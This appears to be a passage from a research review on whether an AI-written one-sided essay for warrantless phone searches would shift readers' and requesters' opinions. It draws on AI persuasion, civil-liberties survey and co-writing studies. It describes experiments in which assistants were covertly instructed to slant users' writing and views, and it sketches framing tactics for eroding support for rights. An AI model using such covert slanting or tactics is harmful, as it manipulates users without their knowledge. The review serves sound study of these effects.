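The versions that changed opinions most did not collect the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second. The instruction to supply facts about the issue was among the best for changing opinions and the worst for signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. The best strategy for signatures, which combined all the others, raised signing by 23.7 points.

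These correlations are imprecise because they rest on only 15 versions. With so few, a correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The researchers offer a plausible reason for a weak link. Opinions changed mainly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who did. People who already agree have little room to move on an opinion scale but may not yet have signed anything.

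An essay could similarly prompt 20 of 1,000 readers who already favour broader police powers to contact a senator, without changing the group's average support. An experiment that measured only opinions would find no effect. The petition figures probably don't apply to essays, because the AI asked each participant to sign and the researchers provided the link immediately afterwards.

### How long the change lasts

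The best evidence on whether one-sided essays have lasting effects comes from op-eds, which are newspaper opinion pieces by outside authors. In *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018) tested five human-written op-eds on 3,571 people from an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and four on 2,181 professionals, including journalists and congressional staff. Each person read one op-ed or none.

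All five pieces argued for libertarian positions. One proposed a flat income tax, and another defended Wall Street. Two of the researchers worked at the Cato Institute, the libertarian think tank whose scholars had written four of the pieces. The institute paid the participants but allowed publication whatever the result.

The online participants moved towards the authors' views by 0.43 to 0.92 steps on seven-point scales, equivalent to about 7 to 15 points on a 100-point scale. According to the paper's *Errata*, the average effect was 0.52 standard deviations for the online participants and 0.28 for the professionals. Republicans moved further than Democrats on average, but both moved in the intended direction.

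The op-eds persuaded readers more than Bai's 200-word messages did, perhaps because people spent two to four minutes reading them. Each op-ed also appeared under the name of a well-known publication, which may have suggested to readers that the argument was sound. The researchers also chose questions that closely matched the arguments in each piece, which tends to produce larger effects than asking about a policy in general.

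Ten days later, about half of the effect remained among the online participants. The researchers had expected it to shrink further by day 30, but it barely did. They tentatively suggest that an op-ed brings certain considerations to the front of the reader's mind, which wears off quickly, and also supplies information, which stays. Dropout had reached 31% by day 30 but was about equal across groups.

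Some of the chatbot experiments also included follow-ups. Among these, *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose to Democratic Societies* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) has the most direct comparison between AI and human persuasion. Participants either chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet about lower tuition fees for undocumented immigrants or watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported the lower fees. The chat and the video had similar effects, both immediately and five weeks later.

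| What people saw | Source | Follow-up | Share of effect left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper op-ed | Coppock and colleagues | 10 and 30 days | about half |
| Chat with GPT-4o | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | 1 month | 36% to 42% |
| Chat with Claude | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Three-minute video | Chen and colleagues, 2025 | 5 weeks | 56% |
| Chat with one of several AI models | Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | 5 to 10 months | 14% |

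These shares depend partly on the measure. The 57% comes from an average of three questions. On the single question about tuition fees, the chat and the video each raised the share of supporters by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 later, so closer to 40% of the initial effect remained.

The last row suggests that the levelling-off in the op-ed experiment was temporary, or at least that it doesn't apply to conversations. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted 2,782 people from their contests between AI and expert persuaders. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the AI had raised much more money than professional canvassers, but neither had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months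 later.

If the effect of the phone-records essay faded at a similar rate, an initial change of 4 points would shrink to about 2 after a month and to just over half a point by the end of the year. A single essay read in January would then have little effect on a November election. A steady supply of essays might have more, but all of these experiments tested only a few texts or conversations on each issue.

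### Getting people to read it

Participants in these experiments had agreed, usually for pay, to read or watch whatever the researchers gave them. Outside an experiment, people skip most of what they could read. In their 2025 framework, Chen and colleagues build on the political scientist John Zaller's two-step account of persuasion, in which a person must receive a message before accepting or rejecting it. The first step determines how many people read an essay, and the second determines how much their views change.

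Experiments of this kind measure only how much a message persuades people who engage with it. To learn how many people would engage, the researchers bought advertisements on Meta's platforms that invited people to talk to a political chatbot. The first campaign cost about $200 and produced 55 conversations. The second offered a dollar per conversation, and of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. If those 73 people had changed as much as the experiment's participants did after five weeks, about 5 percentage points, support among everyone who saw the advertisement would have risen by only 0.04 points.

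Even people who receive a message may hardly look at it. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of a video's experimental effect would remain if it ran as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median answer was 14%, and the range was 1% to 60%. These are educated guesses about videos, but if the median also held for essays, an effect of 4 points in an experiment would fall to about half a point in practice.

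The discount applied to experimental effects can reverse a study's conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. They assumed that the videos would keep 1% of their experimental effect, the lowest expert guess, and that chatbots would keep all of theirs. They acknowledge both assumptions. At the median guess of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per voter persuaded, far less than the chatbots.

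Op-eds have the same limits. Coppock and colleagues estimated that about 400,000 people, or 0.2% of American adults, read an op-ed in a major newspaper. If it changed the minds of a tenth of them, national opinion would shift by 0.02 percentage points. They also say the effects in their experiments may be an upper bound, because real readers can skip a piece if its headline bores or annoys them, and newspapers sometimes print an opposing piece alongside.

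Some people choose to read an essay, by clicking on a headline or asking an assistant for the case for police access. Others come across one they did not ask for, for instance in a newsletter or a social media feed. People who choose an essay probably read it about as attentively as participants in an experiment do, while the others are more likely to skim.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a newsletter sends the essay to 10,000 subscribers, and the 500 who skim it shift their opinions by 2 points on average. Another 200 people look for the essay, read it closely and shift by 4 points. The total shift is initially 1,000 points among the newsletter readers and 800 among those who looked for the essay. But opinions formed through careful reading tend to last longer. If a quarter of the shift remains among the newsletter readers after a month and half remains among the others, the totals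 are 250 and 400 points.

Many people who choose to read an essay presumably agree with it already, and the experiments had conflicting results on whether AI messages move supporters or opponents more. In the first two experiments by Bai and colleagues, the messages worked slightly better on supporters, and someone who started at 80 moved about 3 points further than someone who started at 20. In the 2025 conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated an effect of 15.2 points for people who initially disagreed and 9.4 for participants overall. The format may explain the difference, because a chatbot, unlike a fixed text, can respond to an opponent's objections. If so, an essay read mostly by people who already agree with it could still raise their support, though it would convert few opponents.

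An assistant can also volunteer an argument for police powers, for example to someone who has only asked what the Supreme Court decided in *Chatrie*. Like readers who choose an essay, this person is paying attention, but they did not seek out the argument and may have no firm view yet. Anthropic's guidance that Claude should avoid unrequested persuasion applies here.

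## Survey experiments on opinions about civil liberties

The AI-written messages in these experiments mostly concerned ordinary policy questions such as taxes, tuition fees and smoking. An essay for warrantless phone searches argues for restricting something that many readers regard as a right, but decades of survey research suggest that people defend their opinions about rights no more firmly than their views on tax credits. When interviewers give people a reason to change their minds about a right, roughly as many do so as on healthcare or public spending. The direction in which people move most easily varies more, and seems to depend on who would lose the right, how threatened people feel and how common their view was at the start.

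### Agreement in principle, disagreement in practice

*Fundamental Principles of Democracy* (Prothro and Grigg, 1960) surveyed one in every hundred registered voters in two university towns (Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida). Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with general statements about democracy, including that the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions. The researchers then asked about ten applications of the same principles, and agreement did not reach 90% on any of them. In both towns, most voters said that a Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor, and that if one won a legal election, the people should not let him take office.

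Voters with more education gave more consistent answers, but they still split almost evenly on half of the ten statements. Voters in both towns were unusually well educated, so a national sample might have shown a wider gap between principle and practice.

Because people who would silence a Communist still supported free speech in general, Prothro and Grigg inferred that they were reacting to communism and not to free speech. An essay can exploit this by opening with a statement that privacy matters and then discussing only a robber whom the police had no other way to find, so that readers judge the robber instead of the loss of privacy.

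Concrete cases can also make people more protective of rights. Michigan State University's *Americans Unwilling to Give Up Civil Liberties in Exchange for Enhanced Security* (2002) describes a telephone survey of 1,488 Americans that the political scientists Darren Davis and Brian Silver ran between November 2001 and January 2002, shortly after the September 11 attacks. Nearly 55% were generally unwilling to give the government broader powers against terrorism at the cost of constitutional protections. On specific policies, opposition was often higher:

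| Policy | Opposed |
|---|---|
| Investigating non-violent protesters | 92% |
| Racial profiling | 82% |
| Searching suspected terrorists without a warrant | 77% |
| Monitoring phone calls and email | 66% |
| Detaining terrorism suspects indefinitely | 53% |

But 71% wanted to make it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation, and 60% said that schoolteachers should not have the right to criticise American anti-terrorism policy in class. So answers to the general question were a poor predictor of answers to the specific ones, in both directions. Privacy lawyers and police associations can both use concrete cases. A privacy lawyer could, for example, describe a patient whose phone log reveals a visit to an addiction clinic. The author of a one-sided essay has the advantage of choosing which case the reader sees.

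People's survey answers about rights may also differ from their behavior. In Tallahassee, 42% of the voters Prothro and Grigg surveyed said that a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. Yet a Black candidate had campaigned for that office a few months earlier, and white residents had not tried to stop him. Similarly, an essay that raises stated support for a restriction by several points may have little effect on how its readers act.

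### Two news stories about a Klan rally

*Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance* (Nelson, Clawson and Oxley, 1997) found that what a news story emphasises can change how much tolerance people express. In the first experiment, participants watched one of two local news stories about a rally by the Ku Klux Klan, a white supremacist organisation. One story presented the rally as a matter of free speech, the other as a disruption of public order. Participants who saw the free-speech story were more willing to tolerate the Klan. A second experiment, using a simulated electronic news service, produced the same pattern.

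The stories seem to have worked by changing how much importance participants gave to public order, rather than by supplying a new argument. Most adults already know that police catch criminals and that people value privacy, so an essay on phone records may persuade them to give more weight to catching criminals without telling them much that is new. A note that the essay leaves out the case for privacy might not help such readers much, because they already knew that case.

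Nelson and colleagues compared tolerance among people who read a free-speech story with tolerance among people who read a public-order story. The difference could mean that the first story raised tolerance, that the second lowered it, or both.

### Arguing with people's first answers

Interviewers can test how firmly someone holds an opinion by asking for it, offering a reason against the answer, and asking again. Paul Sniderman, Joseph Fletcher, Peter Russell and Philip Tetlock used this counterargument technique with Canadians for *The Clash of Rights* (1996). They argue that many disputes over rights set one right or value against another, so people sincerely committed to rights can end up on opposite sides. Such people may be open to a good argument from either direction.

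Commercial pollsters use the technique too, so opinions about rights can be compared with opinions on other subjects. *Taking Another Look at Counterarguments* (Marshall, 2018) collects 287 counterargument questions from American polls between 1973 and 2018. In one from 2017, pollsters asked whether all private health plans should have to cover maternity care. When they told supporters that some people would then pay for benefits they do not use, 28% abandoned their answer. When they told opponents that maternity cover could become unaffordable for people who need it, 43% abandoned theirs.

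Across all 287 questions, an average of 38% of respondents gave up their first answer. The average was 38% for healthcare, 37% for military conflicts, 35% for retirement and 50% for the federal budget. According to Marshall, earlier studies of political tolerance and racial attitudes found averages between a third and a half. On this evidence, opinions about rights fall within the normal range. The rate for individual questions ran from 2% to 86%, so the particular argument and how pollsters present it probably matter more than whether the subject is a right.

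These rates are much higher than the effects of political messages in the experiments with control groups, but they measure something different. Marshall counted people who switched to "don't know" or refused to answer the second time, as well as those who took the opposite view. The pollsters also had no control group that they asked twice without raising an objection. A pollster who objects to an answer may seem to be hinting that a different one would be better.

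Each earlier counterargument on the same subject also raised the switching rate by about 4 percentage points, and the rate was about 9 points higher in online polls. Marshall's model predicts that 21% of people who opposed a proposal about war would switch if they were asked early in an offline interview and had heard no previous counterargument. It predicts 60% for people who favoured a proposal on a less familiar subject and were asked late in an online survey, after hearing three counterarguments. The switching rates are useful for comparing subjects but are a poor guide to how many readers an essay would convert, because an essay's reader faces no follow-up question.

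### Whether tolerant people are easier to move

Several studies have found that people who start out tolerant of an unpopular group change their answers more readily than people who start out intolerant. If this held generally, essays for restricting rights would have a built-in advantage over essays for protecting them.

The political scientist James Gibson tested the idea in a 1996 survey of Russians. Interviewers described a situation in which the authorities had barred a group the respondent disliked from running in parliamentary elections. Respondents said whether they supported this decision. They then heard three arguments against their answer and could change it after each one.

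Wikisum's *Gibson*, a set of graduate students' notes on the published article, gives approximate figures. About 67% of respondents were intolerant at first, and about 50% still were after the three arguments. The tolerant share fell from about 23% to 13% among those who heard the opposite arguments. The arguments moved roughly 25% of the intolerant (17 / 67) and 43% of the tolerant (10 / 23).

Gibson suggests that tolerance is vulnerable because it is connected to other democratic values, such as order, that can override it. Surprisingly, people who strongly favoured tolerance were easier to persuade than those who favoured it weakly. Feeling threatened by the group they were asked to tolerate made tolerant people easier to persuade and intolerant people harder. An essay for police powers could use the connection between values by telling readers who care about liberty that victims of crime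 have rights too.

The arguments for intolerance had a higher success rate, but the arguments for tolerance changed more people's answers. They changed the answers of about 17% of all respondents, compared with about 10% for the arguments for intolerance, because intolerant people were almost three times as common as tolerant people.

Careless answers might also explain part of the difference in rates. Suppose that 20% of respondents had no real opinion and picked an answer at random, half on each side. If they all switched after hearing an objection, 43% of those who seemed tolerant would switch (10 of 23 percentage points), compared with 15% of those who seemed intolerant (10 of 67 points). The less common view would then look easier to change even if nobody with a real opinion switched.

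Davis and Silver's American survey can be used to check this because it included policies on which the pro-liberty view was less common than the pro-security view, about as common, and more common. On three of the policies, interviewers gave people an argument against their first answer. For instance, they asked supporters of indefinitely detaining non-citizens suspected of terrorism to suppose that innocent people could be locked up for a very long time without charge, and opponents to suppose that detention would prevent other crimes. The table shows how many people then moved towards the position the argument supported.

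| Policy | Favoured it at first | Supporters who moved towards liberty | Opponents who moved towards security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making it a crime to belong to a terrorist organisation | 71% | 15% | 55% |
| Indefinite detention | 47% | 42% | 43% |
| Racial profiling | 18% | about 39% | 14% |

People on the pro-liberty side were much easier to move on membership of a terrorist organisation, where they were in the minority. On detention, where opinion was almost evenly split, the two sides moved equally. On racial profiling, supporters of the restriction were in the minority and were easier to move. This pattern fits the idea that the less common view is less stable, whichever side it favours.

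Results from three policies cannot settle the matter, because the arguments also differed in quality. The pattern may also arise because people in a minority have heard the majority's arguments more often and already half accept them. Some arguments seem to have backfired. Of those who wanted to criminalise membership, 37% moved further towards security after they were asked to suppose that people might be judged guilty by association.

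*Frihed for Loke såvel som for Thor?* ("Freedom for Loki as well as for Thor?"; Petersen, Slothuus and colleagues, 2007) found that Danes were least tolerant of neo-Nazis and Islamic fundamentalists and most tolerant of the far left. Arguments against people's original positions could change their views. *Freedom for All?* (2010), by the same researchers, found that tolerance was high and hard to reduce when the target group respected democratic rights, even if people disliked the group. Many earlier studies had asked each person about the group they liked least, which is often violent or anti-democratic, and this may be part of the reason tolerance looked fragile in those studies.

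The advantage also does not seem to extend to liberal opinions in general. Marshall tested whether Americans who gave the liberal answer to a policy question switched more often than those who gave the conservative one. The difference was about 2 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

Opposing the phone-records policy also doesn't require the sacrifice that makes tolerance difficult. Someone who lets the Klan march accepts a burden for the benefit of people they despise, but someone who opposes warrantless searches of everyone's location records is protecting their own privacy as well. An essay can change this by describing only criminals' phones. Readers would then be judging the rights of a group they dislike, and Gibson's results would be more relevant.

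### Fear and trust in government

Fear makes people more willing to accept restrictions, but mainly if they trust the government that would enforce them. In *Civil Liberties vs. Security*, Davis and Silver (2004) found that Americans who felt more threatened after September 11 supported civil liberties less, and that people with little trust in government were less willing to trade liberties for security.

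In a statistical model of the survey's results, people who did not fear another attack and never trusted the federal government chose the pro-liberty answer 67% to 72% of the time. People who feared an attack and always trusted the government chose it 46% to 50% of the time. Fear made hardly any difference among people with little trust in the government. Very liberal people who were very worried about another attack chose the pro-liberty answer slightly less often than very conservative people who were not worried at all (64% and 66%). Black Americans were more protective of civil liberties than white Americans at every level of fear, perhaps because they had more reason to expect abuses by the police.

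An essay that describes violent robberies might therefore persuade readers who trust the police but have little effect on readers who don't, because they may see the crime and the police as two separate dangers. However, Davis and Silver measured fear and trust without changing either. People who worry about terrorism may differ from others in many other ways, and making a calm reader anxious for ten minutes may not lead to the same opinions as months of anxiety.

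Experiments on tolerance provide more direct evidence that information about a threat can change opinions. Linda Merola of George Mason University notes that in earlier research, encountering certain kinds of information about a disliked group just once significantly reduced people's tolerance of it, even though Americans grow up learning to support extensive civil liberties. One vivid essay could have a similar effect if it makes readers fear a group.

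Questions that set security against liberty may also exaggerate the conflict between them. Davis and Silver's questions offered no middle position, so people who saw merit in both sides still had to choose one. Krueger, Best and Johnson (2020) describe the trade-off as a leading way of understanding public opinion on surveillance, but note that most research on whether people think in those terms comes from Europe. An essay could avoid the trade-off by claiming that innocent people lose nothing when police search a log that contains no names. This claim would appeal to readers who would refuse to give up privacy if asked.

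*Civil Liberties in Times of Crisis* (2020), by the economist Marcella Alsan and her colleagues, surveyed people in 15 countries during the COVID-19 pandemic about giving up rights to protect public health. Many were willing, especially those who faced greater health risks, and new information changed people's answers. Willingness declined gradually as the pandemic continued and then levelled off, but its link with worry about health stayed about as strong. Support for emergency powers may be highest at the beginning of a crisis, when legislatures are most likely to pass them, so an essay arguing for them then would reach readers already inclined to agree.

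The link between fear and support for restricting civil liberties weakened after September 11. Davis and Silver's team interviewed some of the same people again over the next few years. The correlation between fear of another attack and support for civil liberties was −0.24 in the first survey and −0.13 two years after the attacks. An experiment run in the week after an attack could therefore give a misleading estimate of the same essay's effect in an ordinary year.

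### Opposing messages together and weeks apart

People who follow a public debate usually hear both sides, but often weeks apart. In *Dynamic Public Opinion* (2010), the political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested whether the timing matters. One of their two experiments was about the USA PATRIOT Act, which expanded the government's surveillance powers after September 11. Participants read statements that defended the law as protection against terrorism, statements that attacked it as a danger to civil liberties, or both.

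The effects of the opposing statements cancelled out when people saw them at the same time. When days or weeks passed between the statements, most people ended up closer to the side they had seen last.

This happens because the first message has had time to fade. Suppose, with invented figures, that the phone-records essay raises support by 4 points and a privacy lawyer's article lowers it by 4. Someone who reads both on the same day ends up where they started. If half of the essay's effect fades before they read the article, they end up 2 points less supportive than at the start (2 − 4 = −2). In the reverse order, they end up 2 points more supportive (−2 + 4 = 2). Losing half the effect over a few weeks is realistic, since about half remained in the experiment with newspaper op-eds.

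Some people resisted the latest message. Psychologists distinguish between people who form a judgment while they read and people who form one later from what they remember. The first kind keep their conclusion even after they forget the reasons for it, and they judge new arguments against it. Chong and Druckman encouraged some participants to form judgments as they read by asking them to rate how much each statement raised or lowered their support for the law. Others rated how dynamic the language was, which drew their attention away from their own opinion. Participants who evaluated the arguments as they read had more stable opinions and gave more weight to the earlier message.

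For these readers, the side they read first has the advantage. A debater who reads the phone-records essay closely and decides it is right may discount the lawyer's article three weeks later. A commuter who skims both will probably lean towards the lawyer's side, at least for a while. The average effect of an opposing article would depend on how many readers of each kind the essay had.

Timing matters most when a decision will be made soon. If a police association publishes its essay two days before a vote on search powers, there is little time for the essay's effect to fade or for a reply to reach the same readers. If the vote is six months away, a later essay from the other side could easily have more influence on the result.

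### Civil liberties in the AI experiments

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people to read AI-written essays that argue for restricting a civil liberty. The AI messages supporting a ban on assault weapons probably come closest, since many Americans regard gun ownership as a constitutional right. But that ban would not give the government new powers to watch, silence or detain people.

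The largest experiments cover so many issues that some may well concern police powers or protest. But their main results are averages over all issues, and a single issue usually has too few participants for a reliable estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 experiments had 76,977 participants and 707 issues, or about 109 people per issue. If half of those 109 had been in a control group and answers had a standard deviation of 25 points, the margin of error for one issue would be about 9 points either way, which is as large as the average effect of the conversations.

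Combining forty issues about civil liberties would give a sample of about 4,350 participants and, under the same assumptions, reduce the margin of error to about 1.5 points. Researchers could then compare arguments for restricting rights with arguments for protecting them, and both with arguments about taxes or transport. Most of those participants talked to a chatbot, so the comparison would show whether opinions on rights are unusually easy or hard to change in conversation. Estimating the effect of essays would still require a new experiment in which people read one.

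## Experiments on people who have an assistant write for them

The person who requests an essay may read it more closely than anyone else, because they have to check it, edit it or defend it in class. They also help produce it, and psychologists have found since the 1950s that producing arguments for a view can change a person's opinion more than hearing them does. The essay could therefore change the requester's opinion more than a stranger's, unless the assistant does so much of the work that this effect disappears.

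### How people persuade themselves

Self-persuasion occurs when people change their own opinions by producing arguments themselves. In 1954, the psychologists Irving Janis and Bert King had students take turns giving a talk from a prepared outline while others listened. On two of the three topics, the speakers moved further towards the talk's conclusion than the listeners. Two years later, King and Janis found that students who improvised a talk moved further than students who read a script aloud. Someone who pastes an assistant's essay into a document is more like the script readers.

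*The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player* (Greenwald, 1969) lists several possible explanations. People who have to defend a position look for arguments that support it and may remember those arguments better. They may also trust an argument more if they thought of it themselves, and they can pick arguments that fit their other beliefs. Arguing against their own view may also cause discomfort (cognitive dissonance), which they can relieve by changing the view.

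Greenwald's own experiments suggest that some of the change happens before people start writing. He told students that they would soon write essays for either general or specialised college education, and he assigned the sides. They first judged arguments from both sides. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the others, but those who expected to argue against their own view accepted about equally many from each side. Greenwald then asked for their opinions without having them write the essays. In each of two experiments, students assigned to specialised education favoured it by about 2 points more on a 20-point scale than those assigned to general education. The experiments were small, with 66 and 50 students, and some students may have guessed what he was looking for.

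*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) provides the best estimate of the effect of writing. Thirty-nine laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 participants. Two groups of students spent up to five minutes writing arguments for a university policy they opposed, usually higher tuition fees. Researchers told one of these groups beforehand that they could decline. A third group suggested other policies for the university to consider.

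Compared with a survey taken at least a week earlier, support for the unpopular policy rose by 1.00 point on a nine-point scale among students who felt free to decline, and by 0.97 among those who simply received the instruction. It also rose by 0.47 in the third group, so writing the arguments accounts for about half a point (*d* = 0.31), or between 6 and 7 points on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of these students still opposed the policy, and the average among those who felt free to decline was only 2.6 out of 9.

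The standard version of dissonance theory predicts that attitudes change more when people feel free to refuse, but Vaidis and colleagues found no sign of this. They consider self-persuasion a plausible alternative explanation, though students who wrote against their own view reported more discomfort. The experiment had no group that read someone else's arguments for higher fees, so it cannot show whether writing persuades people more than reading. Earlier results on that point were mixed. In *Role playing, issue importance, and attitude change*, for example, improvised arguments had more effect than passive exposure only on a highly important issue.

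A student who types one sentence and receives a finished essay on phone records has not thought of the arguments or picked the ones that suit her. But she knows she will have to defend the police side, and if Greenwald is right, this may make her judge its arguments more generously. She may also do some of the work herself, for instance by telling the assistant which points to include, and the effect on her probably depends on how much she contributes.

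### Writing with an opinionated assistant

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues provided the first evidence that an AI writing assistant can change its users' opinions on a public issue. They asked 1,506 Americans to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society, as a reply in an online discussion. One group wrote alone. The other two groups saw suggestions from GPT-3 whenever they paused, which they could accept word by word. Hidden instructions made the model argue to one of these groups that social media is good for society and to the other that it is bad.

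Participants with the favourable assistant were twice as likely as the control group to argue in their texts that social media is good, and the critical assistant had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey after the task, 45% of those with the favourable assistant said that social media is good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The shifts in opinion had effect sizes of *d* = 0.22 for the favourable assistant and 0.19 for the critical one. If answers had a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, these shifts would be about 5 points.

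Few participants let the assistant write everything. They wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and took 11.5% entirely from the model. People in a hurry were more likely to express the view that the model's suggestions supported, but the suggestions also clearly affected the texts of those who spent four to six minutes writing.

A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested whether writing with the suggestions matters or whether people just learn new arguments from them. Dolan (2026) describes its two experiments in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In the first, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing. Some wrote alone, some received suggestions favouring the tests, and some read a list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without help.

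People who received the suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position on a five-point scale than those who wrote alone. That equals roughly 12 points on a 100-point scale, a larger effect than most of the AI-written messages had in the experiments with ordinary readers. The suggestions also had a stronger effect than the list. About 30% of the people who saw suggestions accepted none of them, but their opinions shifted too.

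Exposure alone therefore seems to be enough to change opinions, but its timing or form may matter. People see a suggestion while they are deciding what to say, and even those who reject it have to consider it first. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. She mentioned several possibilities, including cognitive dissonance, people inferring their opinions from what they had written, and the AI's arguments coming to mind more easily.

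When an assistant delivers a complete essay, the effect on the requester may be closer to that of the list, because the requester reads the arguments instead of helping to write them. Working through a draft with the assistant paragraph by paragraph is closer to the co-writing experiments. Neither study followed participants long enough to measure whether the effects lasted, although Greenwald cites older research in which opinions lasted longer when people had argued for them than when they had only heard the arguments.

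### Warnings to the person writing

The second experiment by Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested warnings on 1,097 people. The researchers recorded participants' opinions weeks beforehand, then had each person write about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 supplied the slanted suggestions. In one example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, the AI completes a participant's sentence by saying that the death penalty violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment. People who saw such suggestions shifted their opinions towards the AI's position, but the control group did not.

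The researchers warned some participants about the assistant's bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*.

The researchers had expected warnings to help because most people did not notice the slant. About three-quarters of those who received suggestions called them reasonable and balanced. Telling people about the bias made no measurable difference, so a failure to notice it cannot be the whole explanation. But the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit. If the participants were in four equal groups and their answers had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the margin of error for comparing two groups would be about 0.2 points. The researchers could then easily have missed the effect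 of a warning that reduced a half-point shift by a quarter.

Warnings have worked better in tasks with a correct answer. In the three experiments of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified items with help from a biased AI, and messages about its errors made them less likely to copy its bias. In one experiment, however, people kept following the AI's wrong suggestions while it was still making them, and the message helped only later, when they decided alone. People who know a classification may be wrong can look at the item again, but they have no such simple way to check whether police powers should outweigh privacy.

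People who request a one-sided essay already know that it is one-sided, which is what a warning would tell them. The failure of warnings in these experiments suggests that this knowledge may not protect them and that a caveat at the top of the essay would add little. The comparison is imperfect because the participants were trying to express their own views, whereas a student with a debate assignment can treat the essay as an exercise and keep her opinion separate.

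### Arguing against an assistant

An assistant can also take the opposing side and make its user defend a position. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) tested this with 527 American Democrats and Republicans. They assigned participants to argue for or against their own view on an issue such as postal voting or oil drilling. Of the participants, 469 argued with an adversarial or collaborative chatbot based on GPT-5.1, which always defended the other position, and 58 wrote an essay alone. Those who returned two weeks later did the same kind of task on a new topic.

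Two of the outcomes, support for democratic norms and political intolerance, concern civil liberties more directly than opinions on drilling do. Political intolerance broadly means unwillingness to let disliked groups exercise their rights.

Among people who argued their own side, support for democratic norms fell in those who argued against the chatbot relative to those who wrote a solo essay (*d* = 0.35). The p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% interval from about 0.05 to 0.65, so the true effect could be negligible or quite large. The result may also be a fluke, since the researchers tested many outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons and treated this one as exploratory. Among people who argued against their own view, the collaborative chatbot had a better effect on support for norms than the adversarial one (*d* = 0.26). Support rose slightly over the whole study, by 0.19 standard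 deviations of the individual changes, among those who argued against their own view in both sessions. It did not change significantly among people who argued their own side.

Political intolerance changed about as much when people used the chatbot as when they wrote essays alone. With the chatbot, it fell slightly during the first session, by 0.20 standard deviations when people argued their own side and 0.18 when they argued the other. The reduction had disappeared by the start of the second session.

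The study probably underestimated any benefits because many responses could not improve. At the start, 44% already showed the highest possible support for democratic norms, and 40% showed the lowest possible intolerance.

The results for opinions on the issues are more relevant to requested essays. People who argued their own side against the chatbot moved further towards the opposing view than those who wrote alone (*d* = 0.43). People who argued against their own view moved no further with the chatbot than without it. The researchers suggest that hearing an eloquent chatbot defend that view discouraged them from reconsidering it. The AI's arguments seem to have had more immediate effect than the ones people had to think up.

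When an assistant writes an essay at a user's request, it helps the user argue instead of opposing them. A police supporter who gets a one-sided essay on phone records doesn't hear the opposing case that Zhu's participants heard. That person's opinion might become more moderate, at least briefly, if they asked the assistant to play a privacy lawyer and then argued with it.

### Essays that become more neutral

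An assistant can also weaken a writer's position. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, had 100 Americans write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Fifty-five of them, chosen at random, could use GPT-4o mini however they liked. Twenty-eight used it lightly or not at all, and the other 27 had it generate much of the text.

The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy users than among people without access to AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30% of the essays written without AI were neutral, about 51% of heavy users' essays would be. Heavy users also said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice, but they were about as satisfied with them as everyone else.

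Participants chose how much to use the AI, so part of the difference may come from the people rather than the tool. Someone with no firm opinion about money and happiness might be more willing to let an assistant write the essay, and might have written a neutral one anyway. The researchers also used a language model to classify the essays, and they did not measure whether the writers' own opinions became more neutral.

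The drift is sometimes towards one side. Abdulhai and colleagues also had three models revise 86 student essays about self-driving cars. The models often changed an essay's claims, even when asked only to correct the grammar, and the revised essays tended to be more favourable to the cars.

These writers had not told the assistant which conclusion to defend, so the drift should be weaker in an essay that explicitly argues for warrantless searches. The drift matters more when someone asks for "an essay about police and phone records" and expects the assistant to infer their view. They may receive a balanced text and submit it without noticing that it doesn't argue for that view.

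### Requesters who agree, disagree or are undecided

No experiment has compared these three groups after they asked an assistant for an essay in favor of restricting a civil liberty. The co-writing experiments give some idea of how the groups might differ.

People who already agree with the essay they request are the least likely to be critical of it. In the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, people whose views matched the assistant's accepted more suggestions, and only 10% noticed that the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who disagreed. These groups are approximate because the researchers asked about prior views only afterwards, when the assistant had already influenced some of the answers. A police supporter might gain better arguments and more confidence from the essay without a visible change on an opinion scale.

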